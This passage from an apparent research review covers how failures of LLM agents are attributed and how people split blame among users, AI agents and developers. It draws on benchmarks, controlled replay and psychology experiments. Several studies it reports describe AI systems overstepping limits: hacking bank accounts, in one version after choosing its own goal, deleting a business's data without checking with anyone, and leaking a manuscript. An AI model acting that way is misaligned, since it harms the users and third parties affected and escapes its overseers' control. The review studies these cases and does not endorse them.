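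Newer models do much better at identifying the failing step. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several models Who&When traces and asked them to find that step. The shorter runs averaged 9 steps and the longer ones 29.

| Model | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
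| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Qwen 7B (small open model) | 30.2% | 12.7% | 46.4% | 0.0% |

Even with a complete trace, leading models identified the decisive step in at most 52.4% of short runs and 39.3% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long runs, so one more correct answer on the long runs would add 3.6 points. The top models are too close to rank, and the scores are not strictly comparable with those from 2025.

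Some of the difficulty lies in eliciting the answer from the model. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the failing step from the internal activity of smaller models while those models read a trace. With Qwen 7B, the classifiers found the right step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best method of asking the model directly. Part of this gain comes from training the classifiers on labelled traces.

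Errors also spread, which makes their cause harder to find. Guo and colleagues describe a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart. The next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and later steps repeated the mistake. Someone working backwards from the wrong answer would see the error in several steps before reaching the one that introduced it.

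Guo and colleagues' method checks whether each step used its sources faithfully before assigning blame. They tested it on 1,228 failed runs from Who&When and a successor, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted the errors. Its accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, than when the same model judged the whole trace at once.

Some failures have no single culprit. For example, two agents may each act reasonably but in ways that conflict. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts with hypotheses about what went wrong, such as an agent departing from the task's requirements, and tests each one against the full trace. The evidence can support a hypothesis, contradict it or be too weak to decide. The method looks for the agents responsible only after this test, and it can name more than one.

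### Controlled replay

Replaying a failure with one thing changed can test a suspected cause directly. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how a food-delivery company does this with its customer-service agent. The company retrains the agent on the agent's own mistakes, so it has a practical reason to find out which failures were the agent's fault.

An independent review first confirms that something went wrong. Investigators then gather the conversation, the results the tools returned, the company's written procedures and any recent changes to them, and the version of the system that judged the case. Where possible, they replay the failure, changing the model, the instructions (the procedures and prompt) and the tools one at a time. They look for different evidence for each cause.

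| Suspected cause | Evidence | Source of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The wrong decision recurs with the same context and working tools | Agent |
| Written procedure or prompt | The text is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Instructions |
| Tool or surrounding software | Requests go to the wrong place or have the wrong format | Environment or agent |
| Infrastructure | A timeout, a missing file or a failed write | Environment |
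| Judge | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Possibly no failure at all |

The instructions here come from the company and not from the customer, who may have written a perfectly clear complaint.

For the Boston booking, an investigator would save everything the agent had received when it chose the flight. They would then repeat the choice with another model, with the session time added to the request, and with a corrected timetable. Using the saved timetable instead of the live travel site would prevent unplanned changes between runs, which could have occurred when the user tried again.

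Each version still needs several runs. Dan and colleagues compared three models in three kinds of surrounding software on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in success, the choice of model under 3%, and the software 0.3%. Most of the remaining variation was not explained by any of these factors and included chance.

Jiang and colleagues keep a label for failures with several causes or an unknown one. A procedure that changed in the same week as a failure may not have caused it. Changing one thing at a time doesn't give a clear answer when there are two faults, such as the misspelled name and the sold seat, and some failures can't be replayed.

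Forcing an answer in such cases would do harm. If the company blamed the model for a broken tool, it would train the model to work around the tool instead of fixing the tool. A user makes a similar mistake when they keep rewording a request to get past a website error.

Over five rounds of retraining, the share of test conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The experiments compared training methods and did not measure how much the careful attribution contributed.

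### How far to trust the labels

An attribution tool's score depends on the labels that researchers treat as correct. An annotator who only reads a trace has to imagine how the run would have gone if a step had been corrected, and annotators often imagine different outcomes.

Dong and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between their two language models was 0.71 on whether the agent had really failed, but only 0.41 on how it had failed. Kappa between the two human groups was 0.59 on whether the agent had really failed, for a set of runs that included all the models' disagreements. One annotator thought 7.7% of the failure scores on those runs were wrong, and another thought 20.2% were.

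The low agreement on how agents fail is understandable, because different kinds of failure can produce the same actions. Under Dong and colleagues' rules, an agent that keeps clicking a dead button has a planning problem if it cannot think of anything else to try. If it has a workable plan but has not noticed that the button does nothing, it has failed to check.

Choosing the earliest error is also a convention, and it can change who gets blamed. Jiang and colleagues send a case to the people who maintain the tools if the earliest error came from a tool, even when the model made others later. That suits a company deciding what to repair, since the model was working from bad information. But if an agent ignores a notice that a travel site's times are out of date, the earliest error comes from the site, although the agent is also at fault. A user who blames the agent in that case has not necessarily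 misattributed the failure, even if it is labeled as the site's error.

### What is lost when the record is incomplete

Users mostly have far less than a full trace, and missing evidence can shift the blame as well as make it less certain. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, GPT-5.5 changed its verdict on 12 of the 150 runs and Claude Sonnet on 13. The screenshots contained evidence that would have cleared the agent in some runs. Without them, GPT-5.5 identified 8 runs in which the agent had succeeded and the check was wrong, down from 14, and Claude identified 6, down from 10.

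Arslan tested how well an investigator can trace a fault using only the agents' own reports. Six AI agents handled a simulated shipment from raw materials to shop, and each filed a report on its step. Arslan had planted a single fault in the paperwork at a known step, so the correct answer did not depend on annotators. A separate model then tried to identify that step. With agents built on GPT-4.1 mini, it succeeded in 63.9% of cases when given the original documents but in only 26.0% when given the reports.

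The reports hurt accuracy most when none of the agents had named the true source. In those cases, the investigating model found the source 4.1% of the time, while random guessing among the five possible steps would have found it 20% of the time. With the original documents, the model found it in 60.3% of the same cases. The main problem was one line in each report giving the agent's suspected source. Deleting that line raised the success rate from 4.1% to 45.2%.

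When an agent had named the true source, deleting the line that suggested it lowered accuracy from 70.5% to 55.7%. Agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 named the true source more often, and their reports were as useful overall as the documents. An agent's explanation of a failure is therefore about as reliable as its past explanations, and a user with one failed task has no way to know how reliable those were. The Boston user has only one report, written by the agent that booked the flight, whereas Arslan's investigator could compare six.

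## Do users blame the agent to protect themselves?

A user who has only a failed result and the agent's own report can rarely prove what went wrong, which leaves room for a convenient explanation. If the Boston traveller decides that the agent was careless, they need not admit that they forgot to mention the session, and the self-serving bias would push them towards blaming the agent. Only the bias's effect on how people explain failure is relevant to blame, but experiments often study success too, because the usual sign of the bias is a difference between how people explain the two.

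Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004) combined 266 studies in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* and found that people's explanations of their own successes and failures differed by an average of almost one standard deviation (d = 0.96). The difference was much larger in samples from the United States (d = 1.05) than in Asian samples (d = 0.30). These figures do not show how people divide blame with a machine.

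### Pride or ordinary inference

One explanation for the bias is that it protects self-esteem, since a failure hurts less if something else caused it. In 1975 the psychologists Dale Miller and Michael Ross proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on this motive. They argued that people generally try to succeed and expect to, so they credit their own actions when they succeed and suspect that something unexpected got in the way when they fail. Miller and Ross also reviewed the evidence at the time and found some evidence that people claim credit for success, but very little that they avoid blame for failure.

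A user who blames the agent may be protecting themselves, or may be drawing a reasonable conclusion from their beliefs about how often each of them makes mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a user believes one in ten of their requests is badly worded and that the agent makes a serious mistake on three tasks in ten. If the two faults are independent and either one guarantees a failure, the user should expect 37% of tasks to fail. After a failure, the probability that the request was bad is 0.1 ÷ 0.37, or about 27%, and the probability that the agent made a mistake is 0.3 ÷ 0.37, or about 81%. (The two add up to more than 100% because both can happen at once.) Given these beliefs, it is reasonable for the user to blame the agent.

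If three in ten of the user's requests are badly worded, both probabilities should be about 59%, and the user blames themselves too little. Pride may have led them to underestimate how many of their requests are badly worded. Or they may never have found out, because the agent guessed correctly and the task succeeded anyway.

Experiments can help separate the two explanations by varying how much control people have. If people judge responsibility by control, they should take more of both the credit and the blame when they have more control. If they are protecting their self-esteem, they should take credit for successes and blame something else for failures.

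### Experiments with older machines

Most experiments on this question predate 2025 and used desktop computers, a phone app or animated help characters. None of these systems could carry out a long task on its own, so the results are best treated as historical background.

Moon and Nass (1998), in *Are Computers Scapegoats?*, studied 80 people, ten in each of eight conditions. The conditions differed in whether the result was good or bad, whether the computer's personality resembled the participant's, and how much control the participant had. People with a similar computer blamed it less and themselves more after a bad result than people with a dissimilar one did, and gave it more of the credit after a good result. The self-serving bias was weaker, then, when the computer was similar. This may be a kind of loyalty, but people may also have assumed that a similar computer was more competent.

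The effect of control fits ordinary inference better. Participants with more control attributed the result more to themselves, whether it was good or bad.

Youngme Moon's *Don't Blame the Computer* (2003) reported that self-disclosure also weakens the bias, since people who had told a computer personal things were less inclined to blame it for a failure. Diefenbach and Ullrich's *Why We Need to Destroy the Illusion of Speaking to A Human* (2026) notes that people now ask ChatGPT about health, parenting and relationships, including questions they would not dare to ask anybody else. If Moon's result still holds, people who confide in an assistant may be less inclined to blame it when it later gets a booking wrong.

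Other research concerned the animated assistants in Microsoft Office, such as the paper clip that offered help with documents. In *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, Serenko and Cocosila (2004) asked 30 students to imagine four situations at work. In two, the student called up the assistant to learn how to stop a table from splitting across pages. In the other two, the assistant interrupted with a tip about keyboard shortcuts. One situation in each pair ended well and the other ended badly, and the students wrote down the main cause of each outcome.

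| Imagined situation | Named themselves | Named the assistant | Named the help menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student asked for help and found it | 48% | 37% | 15% |
| Student asked for help and did not find it | 56% | 28% | 16% |
| Assistant interrupted with a useful tip | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Assistant interrupted with a confusing tip | 20% | 80% | 0% |

Under the self-serving bias, people would name themselves as the cause more often after a success than after a failure. When the students had asked for help, they named themselves more often after a failure, and when the assistant had interrupted, the difference was slight. The students also rated each cause on a seven-point scale from the agent to themselves. The gaps between success and failure were 0.40 and 0.27 points, in opposite directions, and neither was statistically significant.

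The answers depended much more on who had started the exchange. When the assistant interrupted, most students named it as the cause, whether the ending was good or bad.

Serenko and Cocosila also found that students who considered the successes more important gave the assistant more of the credit. If they had been protecting their self-esteem, they should have kept more of the credit themselves. Thirty students are too few to settle the matter, but Serenko (2007), in *Are interface agents scapegoats?*, found similar results with 202 Office users, who did not consistently take credit for successes and blame the assistant for failures. As the assistant became more autonomous, these users gave it more blame for failures and more credit for successes.

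Participants in the Office study with 30 students only imagined failing. Jia and colleagues gave 31 students a real task, hunting for three hidden treasures with a phone app presented as an intelligent teammate. Each student then received a report ranking them either 1st or 68th out of 74 players. The researchers had assigned these rankings at random, so any difference in how well the winners and losers had actually played was due to chance.

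Winners tended to report more control over the game than losers did, as the bias predicts, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). The ranking did not significantly affect whether students thought the app had acted deliberately (p = 0.15). The less sociable students did claim more control when they won, but those who lost saw less intention in the app's behaviour than those who won, which doesn't look like blaming the app.

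Neither question was about who was responsible for the ranking. A student who believes they came 68th also has good reason to doubt that they were in control, so even a clear difference would have been consistent with both explanations.

*Who gets the fame, who is to blame?* (Christoforakos, Borodkow and Diefenbach, 2020) examined a task without a success or failure outcome. In the study, 266 people designed a birthday card with online software, then rated how responsible they and the software were for the result on separate five-point scales. On average, they rated the software 3.70 and themselves 3.18. People who saw the software as more autonomous held it more responsible (a correlation of 0.39), although a birthday card gave them little reason to protect their pride. This supports the inference explanation, but the study only measured perceived autonomy and did not vary it, so it cannot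 show which judgement influenced the other.

The separate scales also show that people do not divide a fixed amount of responsibility between themselves and the software. Participants who assigned more to the software tended to assign less to themselves, but the correlation was only −0.30, whereas a perfect trade-off would give −1. Many people evidently thought that both were responsible, or that neither was.

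People may claim more credit for a result when it is clearly good. Diefenbach and Ullrich argue that people see themselves as the main creators of work they have largely delegated to AI. They cite Du and Lins's *My Fault, Not AI's Fault* (2024), a paper on self-serving bias in how employees attribute accountability to AI, to support the point that people overestimate their own share of a task when the outcome benefits them. That point concerns credit, and a user who overestimates their part in a good report written by an agent could still accept blame for a bad one.

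### More responsibility for the human when the partner is an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants held a human more responsible for a team's mistake when the human's teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person. They did this even when they imagined being that human, a pattern that the self-serving bias does not predict.

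The participants read about a human who handled loan applications at a bank in a team with either an AI system or a human colleague. They then read that an internal investigation had found that the team made a mistake, such as discriminating between applicants, with no hint about which member was at fault. Participants rated responsibility on sliders from 0 to 100, where a higher number meant more responsibility for the human, or for the first employee if both members were human.

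| Study | Participants | Person judged | Mistake | With an AI | With a colleague | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 602 | Somebody else | Falsified finances and excessive loans | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13.2 |
| 2 | Same 602 | Somebody else | Wrong file numbers | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 296 | Oneself | Loans that customers could not repay | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10.4 |
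| 4 | 601 | Somebody else | Discriminatory lending | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9.0 |
| 4 | Same 601 | Oneself | Discriminatory lending | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10.3 |

The paper also gives a higher figure for the falsified finances, with a difference of 14.2 points, but its overall effect for Study 2 (12.15 points) matches the lower figure. The differences in the table correspond to d values between 0.24 and 0.71.

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect of an AI teammate is strong enough to override the self-serving bias, but their results suggest that the two operate together. Study 4 gave every participant the same scenario but asked some to judge themselves and others to judge a person called Jo. Those judging themselves gave themselves 9.8 points less than the others gave Jo when the teammate was a colleague, and 8.5 points less when it was an AI. The two gaps did not differ significantly. People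 went easier on themselves in both kinds of team, and an AI teammate raised the human's share by about the same amount whether participants were judging themselves or Jo.

However, participants may go easier on themselves than on Jo for a reason other than to protect their pride: they may honestly believe that they would never discriminate against a loan applicant, while knowing nothing about Jo. Study 3 offers a more direct sign of self-protection. For each additional point of threat to their self-worth that participants reported on a seven-point scale, they took about 2 points less responsibility. But participants paired with an AI did not feel significantly more threatened than those paired with a colleague, so threat cannot explain why they accepted more responsibility.

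The sliders may also have exaggerated the effect. In Studies 2 to 4, the human was at one end and the AI teammate at the other, so participants could hold the human more responsible only by holding the AI less responsible. They could not blame both fully, or blame the bank's rules or the applicants' documents. Study 1 produced the smallest difference, and its slider ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", so the AI was not the only alternative. But Study 1 also used one question instead of three, so the slider format may not explain the smaller difference.

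### Why people might excuse the AI

Nyilasy and colleagues explain their result by perceived autonomy, meaning how free someone seems to choose and act. People blame an employee less for following an order than for doing the same thing without being told to. In a loan team, they may see the AI as an employee under orders, because its developers limited what it could do and the bank gave it a narrow role. The human seems to be the one who could have questioned or overruled the AI.

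Study 2 tested this explanation by asking which team member seemed more autonomous. On another 100-point scale, participants rated the human at about 70 when the teammate was an AI and about 53 when it was a colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.15-point effect on responsibility, or less than half.

Even the 5.3 points are open to doubt, because participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Some may have rated the human as more autonomous to match the blame they had already given. A firmer test would vary the AI's autonomy directly, for example by telling half of the participants that it could approve loans without asking anyone.

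Study 4 tested whether people excuse an AI because it seems to lack a mind. Participants rated the AI lower than a colleague on abilities such as telling right from wrong and making plans (about 3.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.6 to 5.0). But these ratings did not predict how much responsibility they gave the human, so a more humanlike agent would not necessarily attract more blame. The avatar in the birthday-card experiment had no effect on the software's share of responsibility either.

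Perceived autonomy can reconcile these results with the older ones if people assign responsibility to whoever seems to have been in control. Office users blamed the assistant more when it acted on its own, and people with more control over Moon and Nass's computer blamed themselves more. If participants in 2026 thought of the bank's AI as tightly constrained, they would have seen the human as in control and blamed the human. This would explain the results without people having become more willing to excuse machines.

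"Responsible" can also mean either having caused an error or having to answer for it, as a manager answers for a trainee's work. Participants who gave themselves 56 points out of 100 may have meant that a human must answer for what an AI does, rather than that their own work had probably introduced the mistake. A user who accepts responsibility in that sense may still believe that the agent misread the timetable, and would then have no reason to rewrite the request when trying to fix the failed task.

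### Why the findings seem to conflict

Tests of the self-serving bias compare success with failure while the partner stays the same, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared two kinds of partner in teams that all failed. The invented numbers below show how much responsibility, out of 100, a user might take for a task.

| | Task succeeded | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human assistant | 60 | 45 |
| AI agent | 70 | 55 |

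This user shows a self-serving bias, taking 15 points less responsibility after a failure than after a success with either partner. The user also takes 10 points more responsibility when the partner is an AI. Both effects can be real at once. Moon and Nass, Serenko, and Jia and colleagues studied only the bottom row, using older machines instead of an agent. Nyilasy and colleagues studied only the right-hand column.

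The experiments also differ in whether the failure was real, which could affect the results. An imagined failure has no consequences, so people may accept more blame for it than for a missed session or a lost deposit. This might explain why participants in the bank scenarios were so ready to blame themselves. But the bias was not consistently stronger in the real tasks. Moon and Nass found that it depended on the computer's personality, and the treasure hunt produced no significant overall effect. Participants in Study 4 also judged themselves more leniently than Jo, even though they only imagined the failure.

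The kind of harm may matter too. People may feel that only a human can answer for a moral wrong such as discriminatory lending, whereas a flight that arrives too late is just a nuisance. Study 2 included a milder mistake, in which the team put wrong file numbers on applications and another team had to work overtime to correct them. The AI effect was 11.1 points for this mistake and 13.2 for the serious one, which was not a significant difference, so the severity of the harm seems to matter little. But even the filing error burdened other people, and no scenario involved a loss that fell only on the person who had used the AI.

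The difference between a teammate and a delegate probably matters more for users of agents. In the bank scenarios, the human and the AI shared the work, so the human could have made the mistake directly. The Boston traveller wrote one sentence and left the rest to the agent. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports experiments in which participants saw the AI as the greater cause when a human set the goal and the AI chose the means, and the human as the greater cause when the human chose both. Users who give an agent a goal and let it work out the steps may well blame it more than the bank's employees blamed their AI.

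The same experiments support part of Nyilasy and colleagues' finding. When the researchers swapped the roles of the human and the AI, participants judged the human to be more of a cause than the AI, even when both performed the same action. An AI agent might therefore get more blame than its user but less than a human assistant would for the same booking.

Finally, people may explain a failure differently in private than in front of others. Serenko and Cocosila point out that blaming something else can protect a person's public image, but can also damage it if that person clearly had power over the result. An employee who tells a manager that "the AI did it" may seem to be admitting that nobody checked its work. Summer Yue may have had this in mind when she publicly called the loss of her emails a "rookie mistake." In Study 1, Nyilasy and colleagues found that participants' tendency to present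 themselves in a good light did not predict how much responsibility they took. But that tendency is a personality measure, and the participants only answered a questionnaire, without having to explain the failure to a boss or a customer.

### Comparisons that nobody in these experiments made

None of these experiments compared an AI agent with a human assistant on both successful and failed tasks, so they can't provide real numbers for all four cells of the table above. None of them had people give a long task of their own to an agent built on a current language model and then see it fail. The participants in the bank experiments did not use an AI.

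Most of these experiments also let participants blame only the person or the machine. Those options are too narrow for delegated work, where a user needs to choose among the agent, the instructions and the environment. Serenko and Cocosila's students could answer in their own words, and about one in six blamed the help menu for the failed search. Some participants who blamed the machine in other experiments might have chosen a third option if they had been offered one.

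A more basic gap is that none of the experiments distinguished participants' mistaken judgements from correct ones. The researchers invented the result of the treasure hunt, and they never specified who was at fault in the bank scenarios. The experiments can therefore show that participants shift blame when the outcome or the partner changes, but not whether they shift it towards or away from the true cause.

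Researchers could close this gap by planting the fault, as Arslan did with the simulated shipment. They could have people use an agent to make a series of bookings, and arrange for some to fail because of the agent, some because the request lacks a detail and some because a timetable is wrong. They could reveal the cause of each early failure, so that participants learn how often each kind of fault occurs. They could then stop revealing causes and have half of the participants use their own requests and the other half use requests written by someone else, with the same faults in both sets. If people still blamed the agent more when the request was their own, not knowing how often requests were at fault could not be the reason, and self-protection would be the likelier explanation.

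## How does an agent's independence shift blame between it and its user?

In the experiments on self-serving bias, people tended to blame whichever party seemed to be in control. The Boston traveller gave the agent most of the control by delegating the booking. This suggests that a more independent agent will get more of the blame for a failure and its user less. Experiments mostly support the prediction about the agent, but the user's share is harder to predict because people also consider what the user asked for and could have prevented.

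### From cause to blame

In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) describe blame as the result of a series of questions, a process they call the path model. An observer first notices that an event broke a norm, such as the expectation that a booked flight will arrive in time, and then asks whether a person or group caused it. If nobody did, the observer may feel angry or sad but has no one to blame. If somebody did, the observer asks whether that person or group acted intentionally.

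If the act was intentional, the observer considers the person's reasons, and a good justification leaves little blame. If it was unintentional, the observer asks whether the person should have prevented the event (obligation) and whether they could have (capacity). People may go through these steps quickly and unconsciously. But Malle and colleagues argue that anyone who blames somebody aloud must be ready to give reasons. It is acceptable to say that an act is just wrong without knowing why, but not to say that someone deserves blame without being able to explain why.

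The unintentional path usually applies to a failed errand. The traveller's agent meant to book that flight, but not to make the traveller late.

| Question | The agent | The user |
|---|---|---|
| Did it cause the late arrival? | Yes, it chose the flight | Yes, if a fuller request would have changed the choice |
| Did it do so intentionally? | No | No |
| Should it have prevented it? | Yes, if agents ought to check arrival times | Yes, if users ought to mention their appointments |
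| Could it have prevented it? | Yes, if it could read the programme or ask | Yes, if the user knew the session time |

Independence matters most for the last question, whether the agent could have prevented the failure. An agent that can open files, compare websites and ask questions has several ways to prevent a late arrival, while a program that only runs a fixed search has none. A user who hands over these choices has fewer chances to step in. But a user who approved the payment when prompted could in principle have stopped it, so the path model predicts more blame for that user, even though people approve nearly every prompt they see.

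Whether people think an agent has a mind matters earlier in the process of assigning blame. Only something with a mind can act intentionally, and someone who sees the agent as a mechanism may attribute the failure directly to its user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues tested the model with 199 American mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). The jurors read about accidental harms involving generative AI and divided the fault among the victim, the user and the company that deployed the AI. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each party's part in the harm, using the researchers' short descriptions. When two parties had both contributed unintentionally, the one with more obligation and capacity to prevent the harm received at least as much fault in 84% of cases, compared with 58% if the shares had been shuffled at random. Parties with identical answers received shares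 within ten points of each other in only 37% of cases, compared with 27% by chance. So the model is better at predicting who gets more blame than how much each party gets. The test covered only people and companies, not the AI itself.

### Autonomy and the human's role

In *Who Should I Blame?*, Kim and Hinds (2006) drew on observations of a hospital delivery robot to design an experiment that varied whether a robot acted autonomously and whether it explained its behaviour. People gave the more autonomous robot more credit and more blame. Explanations reduced the blame people placed on other participants, but not on the robot. According to *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots*, autonomy had this effect even though the autonomous behaviour did not directly contribute to the task. People may therefore respond to a general impression of independence without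 checking whether an independent choice caused the failure.

Even a label can create that impression. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2024) used 24 short accounts of accidents, such as a factory worker being injured by a metal rod on a production line. Half the accounts each participant read involved an "autonomous robot" and half a "machine", with everything else the same. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the robot 0.29 points more than the machine in one study and 0.35 points more in another. They also rated the robot higher on mental abilities such as self-control, but not on the capacity to feel. The difference in rated mental abilities statistically explained part of the difference in blame.

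These effects are small, and they did not reduce the blame on the human. In the first study, participants blamed the manager responsible for safety equally whether the accident involved a robot or a machine. The path model can explain this, because calling the machine a robot did not change what the manager should or could have done.

An AI system's apparent autonomy is also hard to manipulate in written descriptions. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, tried to vary it and got a negative result, but they did not conclude that autonomy is irrelevant to blame.

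Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan found a much larger shift. They asked 164 people to divide the blame for failed tasks among a human, a robot and environmental factors, in scenarios that emphasized one of the three. According to the abstract, reproduced in NC State's *Darn You, R2! When Do We Blame Robots?*, people blamed the human most and the environment least overall. They blamed a non-autonomous robot almost as little as the environment, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. NC State goes slightly further in its summary, saying that participants usually blamed the robot when it was autonomous.

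The summary also shows that the human operated the non-autonomous robot but only monitored the autonomous one. In Dawtry and Callan's study, the manager's role stayed the same, and so did the manager's blame. Together, the two results suggest that people blame a human less when the human has less to do with the failure, and that making the machine more independent is not enough by itself. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick report a similar pattern for vehicles and soldiers, with people shifting blame to other parties as the human became less involved in the harm.

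### An AI told to make money

María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado varied an AI's independence in more detail in the five experiments of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. British and American participants read that an AI had hacked hundreds of bank accounts after talking to a user called Henry Brown. In the low-agency version, Brown told it to make money by breaking into the accounts. In the medium-agency version, he asked it only to "generate money quickly", and it chose to hack the bank. In the high-agency version, Brown only mentioned his political plans, and the AI decided for itself that it needed money.

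Two further experiments used the low and medium versions. One added the AI's developer to the story, and the other described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Between 50 and 82 people read each version. They rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame every party fully.

| Version | User | AI | Developer |
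|---|---|---|---|
| Low agency | 87 | 47 | – |
| Medium agency | 50 | 74 | – |
| High agency | 49 | 73 | – |
| Low agency, AI in two parts | 93 | Model 48, tool 50 | – |
| Medium agency, AI in two parts | 28 | Model 70, tool 79 | – |
| Low agency, with developer | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| Medium agency, with developer | 36 | 68 | 82 |

Participants blamed Brown far more than the AI in the low version, where he ordered the hack, but blamed the AI more in the medium version, where it chose to hack. The reversal was sharpest when the AI had two parts, with blame for Brown falling from 93 to 28 and blame for the language model rising from 48 to 70.

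However, Brown's intent changed along with the AI's independence. The low-agency text called him malicious and had him order a crime, while in the medium-agency text he made an innocent but careless request. In the path model, this moves him from the intentional path to the unintentional one, which should reduce his blame however independent the AI is. The high-agency version supports this reading, since the AI now chose its own goal as well as the means, yet neither party's blame changed by more than a point. A cleaner test would keep Brown's request the same and vary only how much freedom the AI had to decide how to meet it.

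Reversing the roles provides better evidence about independence, because it compares a human and an AI doing the same thing. Participants gave 87 points of blame to a human who hacked the accounts on an AI's orders, but only 47 to an AI that did so on a human's orders. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free to refuse. When the hacker had also chosen the method, a human got 94 and an AI got 74, so the gap halved from 40 points to 20.

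In the low-agency version, participants rated the hack about as unlikely without Brown (24 out of 100) as without the AI (22), but they blamed Brown 40 points more than the AI. So they were not simply blaming whoever made the difference to the outcome.

In the medium version, the user's blame also fell from 50 to 28 when the AI was split into two components, while the average blame for the AI components stayed at about 74. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility across the parties they are told about. Some of the drop may have come from a change in the story, because the single-AI version said that Brown wanted the money for a political campaign and the two-component version didn't. But the drop is still large when compared with the first of the five experiments, which had a single AI and no campaign, and where the user's blame was 45. Participants also blamed the tool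 more than the model, although the model had planned the hack.

### When neither takes orders from the other

People sometimes blame a machine just as they would blame a human for the same thing. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) ran three studies with 628 people in total, using scenarios about driving, medicine and military decisions. In these scenarios, a human and a machine acted independently, and each could follow or break a norm. Participants put more blame on whichever had broken the norm, whether it was the human or the machine.

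This seems to conflict with the 20-point gap in the bank story. The results probably differ because Brown's AI acted on a request, while the humans and machines that Meier and colleagues described did not take instructions from each other. An AI working for someone may still look partly like that person's tool, as the bank's loan system probably did to Nyilasy and colleagues' participants. Agents that run errands always act on a request, so people can still blame the users, however much freedom those users give their agents.

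In the third study, blaming one party more went with blaming the other less. That also differs from Dawtry and Callan's result, where blaming the robot more did not reduce the blame given to the manager. The manager had a standing duty to prevent accidents of any kind, whereas an independent driver or doctor may have no duty to prevent a machine's mistake. A user who instructed an agent and could have checked the result is probably somewhere in between.

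### The developer as a target

Blaming the developer also blames the agent in the sense that the fault still lies in the model or its software. But the developer has a duty to prevent the failure and the ability to do so, which people may doubt that an AI has. In Carro and Lagnado's medium-agency version, the developer had done too little safety testing to catch the problem, while in the low-agency version it had discovered the danger and released the AI anyway to beat competitors. Participants gave the developer about 80 points of blame in both versions.

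Adding the developer to the medium-agency story lowered the user's blame from 50 to 36. The AI's blame fell from 74 to 68, not a significant change. Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human changes how people judge the other humans but not how they judge the AI.

The evidence for that contrast is weak. The fall in the user's blame was only just significant (p = 0.044), and there was no significant difference between the falls in the user's and the AI's blame. The developer version also left out the political campaign, which complicates this comparison too. Compared with the first experiment, where the user got 45 and the AI 78, adding the developer lowered both by 9 or 10 points. But the developer version also said that Brown had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. If that detail made him look worse, adding the developer may have reduced his blame by more than the figures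 show.

Results from Lima and colleagues also suggest that people sometimes shift blame from a machine to its developer or user. Participants who mentioned either one when explaining their judgement of an AI system blamed the system less than other participants did.

In the low-agency version, including the developer made no difference to the user's blame (88 with the developer, 87 without). A company's recklessness does not excuse somebody who ordered a crime. A user whose booking fails is more like the medium-agency Brown, and knowing that the developer had skipped a relevant test could well make the user's vague request seem more forgivable.

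### When the AI cannot bear the blame

A court cannot hold an AI system at fault, because an AI system is not a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues used this fact to test how people reassign the AI's share of the blame. Each mock juror read two of four scenarios and divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. The researchers then explained that the AI could not bear fault, and the jurors divided the fault again among the other three.

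In the first round, 36% of jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. That is less than the bank experiments would suggest, but the jurors had been trained in what counts as legal fault, and any fault they gave the AI reduced another party's share. They blamed the AI more often when it leaked a manuscript (40% of judgements) or deleted a business's data (37%) than when it was involved in a fake kidnapping (16%) or a harmful diet plan (10%). The researchers had written the leak and deletion scenarios so that the deployer also contributed to the harm.

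The data-loss scenario resembles the PocketOS deletion. The victim managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. One juror gave the AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted the data "without checking with anyone first", and saw no separate fault in the company behind it. Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it. Jurors may therefore excuse the deployer if they regard the AI as independent, but not if they see it as the deployer's product.

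Three jurors who had started with identical figures for the leaked manuscript show how differently people moved the AI's share.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, first round | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror A, second round | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
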